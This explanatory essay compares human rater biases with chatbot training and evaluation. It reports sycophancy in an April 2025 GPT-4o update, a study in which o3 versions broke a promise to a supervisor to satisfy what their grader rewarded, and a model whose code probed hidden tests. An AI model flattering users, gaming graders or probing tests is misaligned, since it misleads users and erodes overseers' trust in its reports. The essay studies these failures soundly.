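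Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers selected them to cover the chatbots' whole range of confidence, and the chatbots answered only 50% to 63% correctly. People used to easier questions might reasonably have expected better. The choice of questions can't explain the effect of length, because the researchers varied length deliberately.

Participants mostly lacked the expertise to check the answers, like the people who trusted a confident adviser's estimate of a stranger's weight. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters preferred answers with factual errors to ones that were too short or ungrammatical. Asking raters to judge accuracy separately may not help much. In that study, scoring each quality separately made AI judges more accurate but did not significantly improve the judgments of paid human raters.

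The confidence heuristic therefore carries over to people who read chatbots' answers. Training on their ratings may make chatbots overconfident, as competing for clients made human advisers overconfident, but this is less certain. The chatbots in these experiments are also several generations old.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it too agreeable. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

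OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping this behaviour in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, so the company released it, a decision it later called wrong.

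The trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. Thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences both measure whether people like the answers. Ambady and Rosenthal's study of silent teaching clips had the same weakness.

A user who gives a thumbs-up to flattery may have mistaken it for good advice, may be returning the kindness, as some students seem to do for lenient grades, or may be truthfully reporting that the reply was pleasant. OpenAI's account doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It is also a company's early assessment of one release that combined several changes, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train one version with them and an otherwise identical version without them.

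### Learning what the grader rewards

Besides learning to favor long answers, a model could learn to work out what its grader rewards and supply it, even against its developer's wishes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model that were saved at different stages of training and had received no safety training.

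1. The researchers made two copies of a version and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles.
2. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.
3. Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. Breaking the promise was the way to complete the task.

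Two copies of a model from late in training read documents about what their grader rewarded. The copy whose documents said the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy whose documents said it rewarded honesty. With a version from early in training, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the honesty documents caused most of the difference.

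The researchers also tested conflicts over pure style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, which makes no difference to how a program runs. Across 14 programming tests, later versions generally followed the grader's supposed taste more strongly. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

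The study used a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have affected the model's behaviour in other ways. The graders in the documents were automated programs rather than people. The study is therefore direct evidence that a model's behaviour can come to depend on what its grader rewards, but it applies to models that learn from human raters only by analogy. People are less consistent than a program, which may make their preferences harder to learn, but they may also be easier to fool.

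### What does not carry over

A written answer has no face or voice, so the findings about attractive teachers, halting lecturers and silent video of musicians don't apply. They may apply to chatbots that speak or appear on screen. Leaderboards also hide the chatbot's name until after the vote, which removes the kind of status advantage that helped a Nobel laureate's paper, but traces of identity may remain. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that when a comparison began partway through a conversation, models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

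Reputation offers little protection against confident errors during training. People turn against a confident witness or adviser once they learn of a mistake, but someone comparing two anonymous answers has no track record to consult. About 60% of the users on Scale AI's leaderboard made three comparisons or fewer. A company can lose customers when its chatbot is confidently wrong, but it can't tell from those losses which answers to correct.

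People are also limited in how far they can adapt to their raters. A dull lecturer cannot quickly learn to perform like Michael Fox, and most doctors have professional reasons not to prescribe whatever a patient asks for. A developer can adjust a chatbot using far more ratings than a teacher will receive in a lifetime, and every user then gets the result. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Studies of human performers may therefore underestimate how much raters' tastes can change a model's behavior.

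| Finding about people | Does it carry over? | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Raters favour longer or better-presented work | Yes | Direct, though part of the preference may be for real quality |
| Confident wording and long explanations raise trust | Yes for readers, uncertain for the effect of training | Direct for readers, preliminary for training |
| Raters reward people who please them | Yes | One well-documented case with several possible causes |
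| People learn to give evaluators what they reward | Yes, perhaps more strongly | Direct for automated graders, analogy for human raters |
| Expertise helps but does not remove the problem | Probably | Direct from clinicians, but without an independent check |
| Raters with an incentive attend more to substance | Probably | Analogy |
| Immediate ratings miss delayed results | Probably, since users often rate advice before trying it | Analogy |
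| Looks, voice and status affect ratings | Not in anonymous text | Analogy |
| Exposed errors damage a confident speaker | Hardly at all during training | Analogy |

### What is easier with models

Some reforms are easier to apply to chatbots than to people. Developers can easily hide a chatbot's name and remove bold text and emojis before raters see an answer. A chatbot can also answer the same question a hundred times for a hundred raters, whereas Carrell and West needed years of records to compare calculus teachers. With so many votes, the operators of a leaderboard can estimate even small biases. In May 2026, Arena began correcting for raters' tendency to favour the answer on the left in some of its comparisons.

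Style is also easier to vary, but changing it may change the substance too. When Hosking and colleagues told chatbots to be cautious, the share of answers that refused the request rose from 3.5% to 24%. Researchers still have to check that two versions of an answer make the same claims.

Unlike human witnesses, models also have a measurable form of confidence, the probability they assign to an answer. Steyvers and colleagues used it to choose the wording of chatbots' explanations, so that the explanations expressed uncertainty when confidence was low. Readers were then better at judging the chatbots' accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

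Automatic checks can give developers the objective standard that essay markers and wine judges lack. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, or compare a mathematical result with a known answer. Open-ended advice is harder to check, so developers may use another AI model as the judge. Feuer et al. (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that AI judges also put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

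Models can exploit automatic checks too. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal information about its task's hidden tests.

A check can also reward the wrong thing without any cheating. Arena ranks AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a command line, by their behavior as well as by votes. Until September 2026, one of its scores measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Agents earned no credit for getting things right the first time, and making more mistakes gave them more chances to do well. Arena now scores every turn it can judge.
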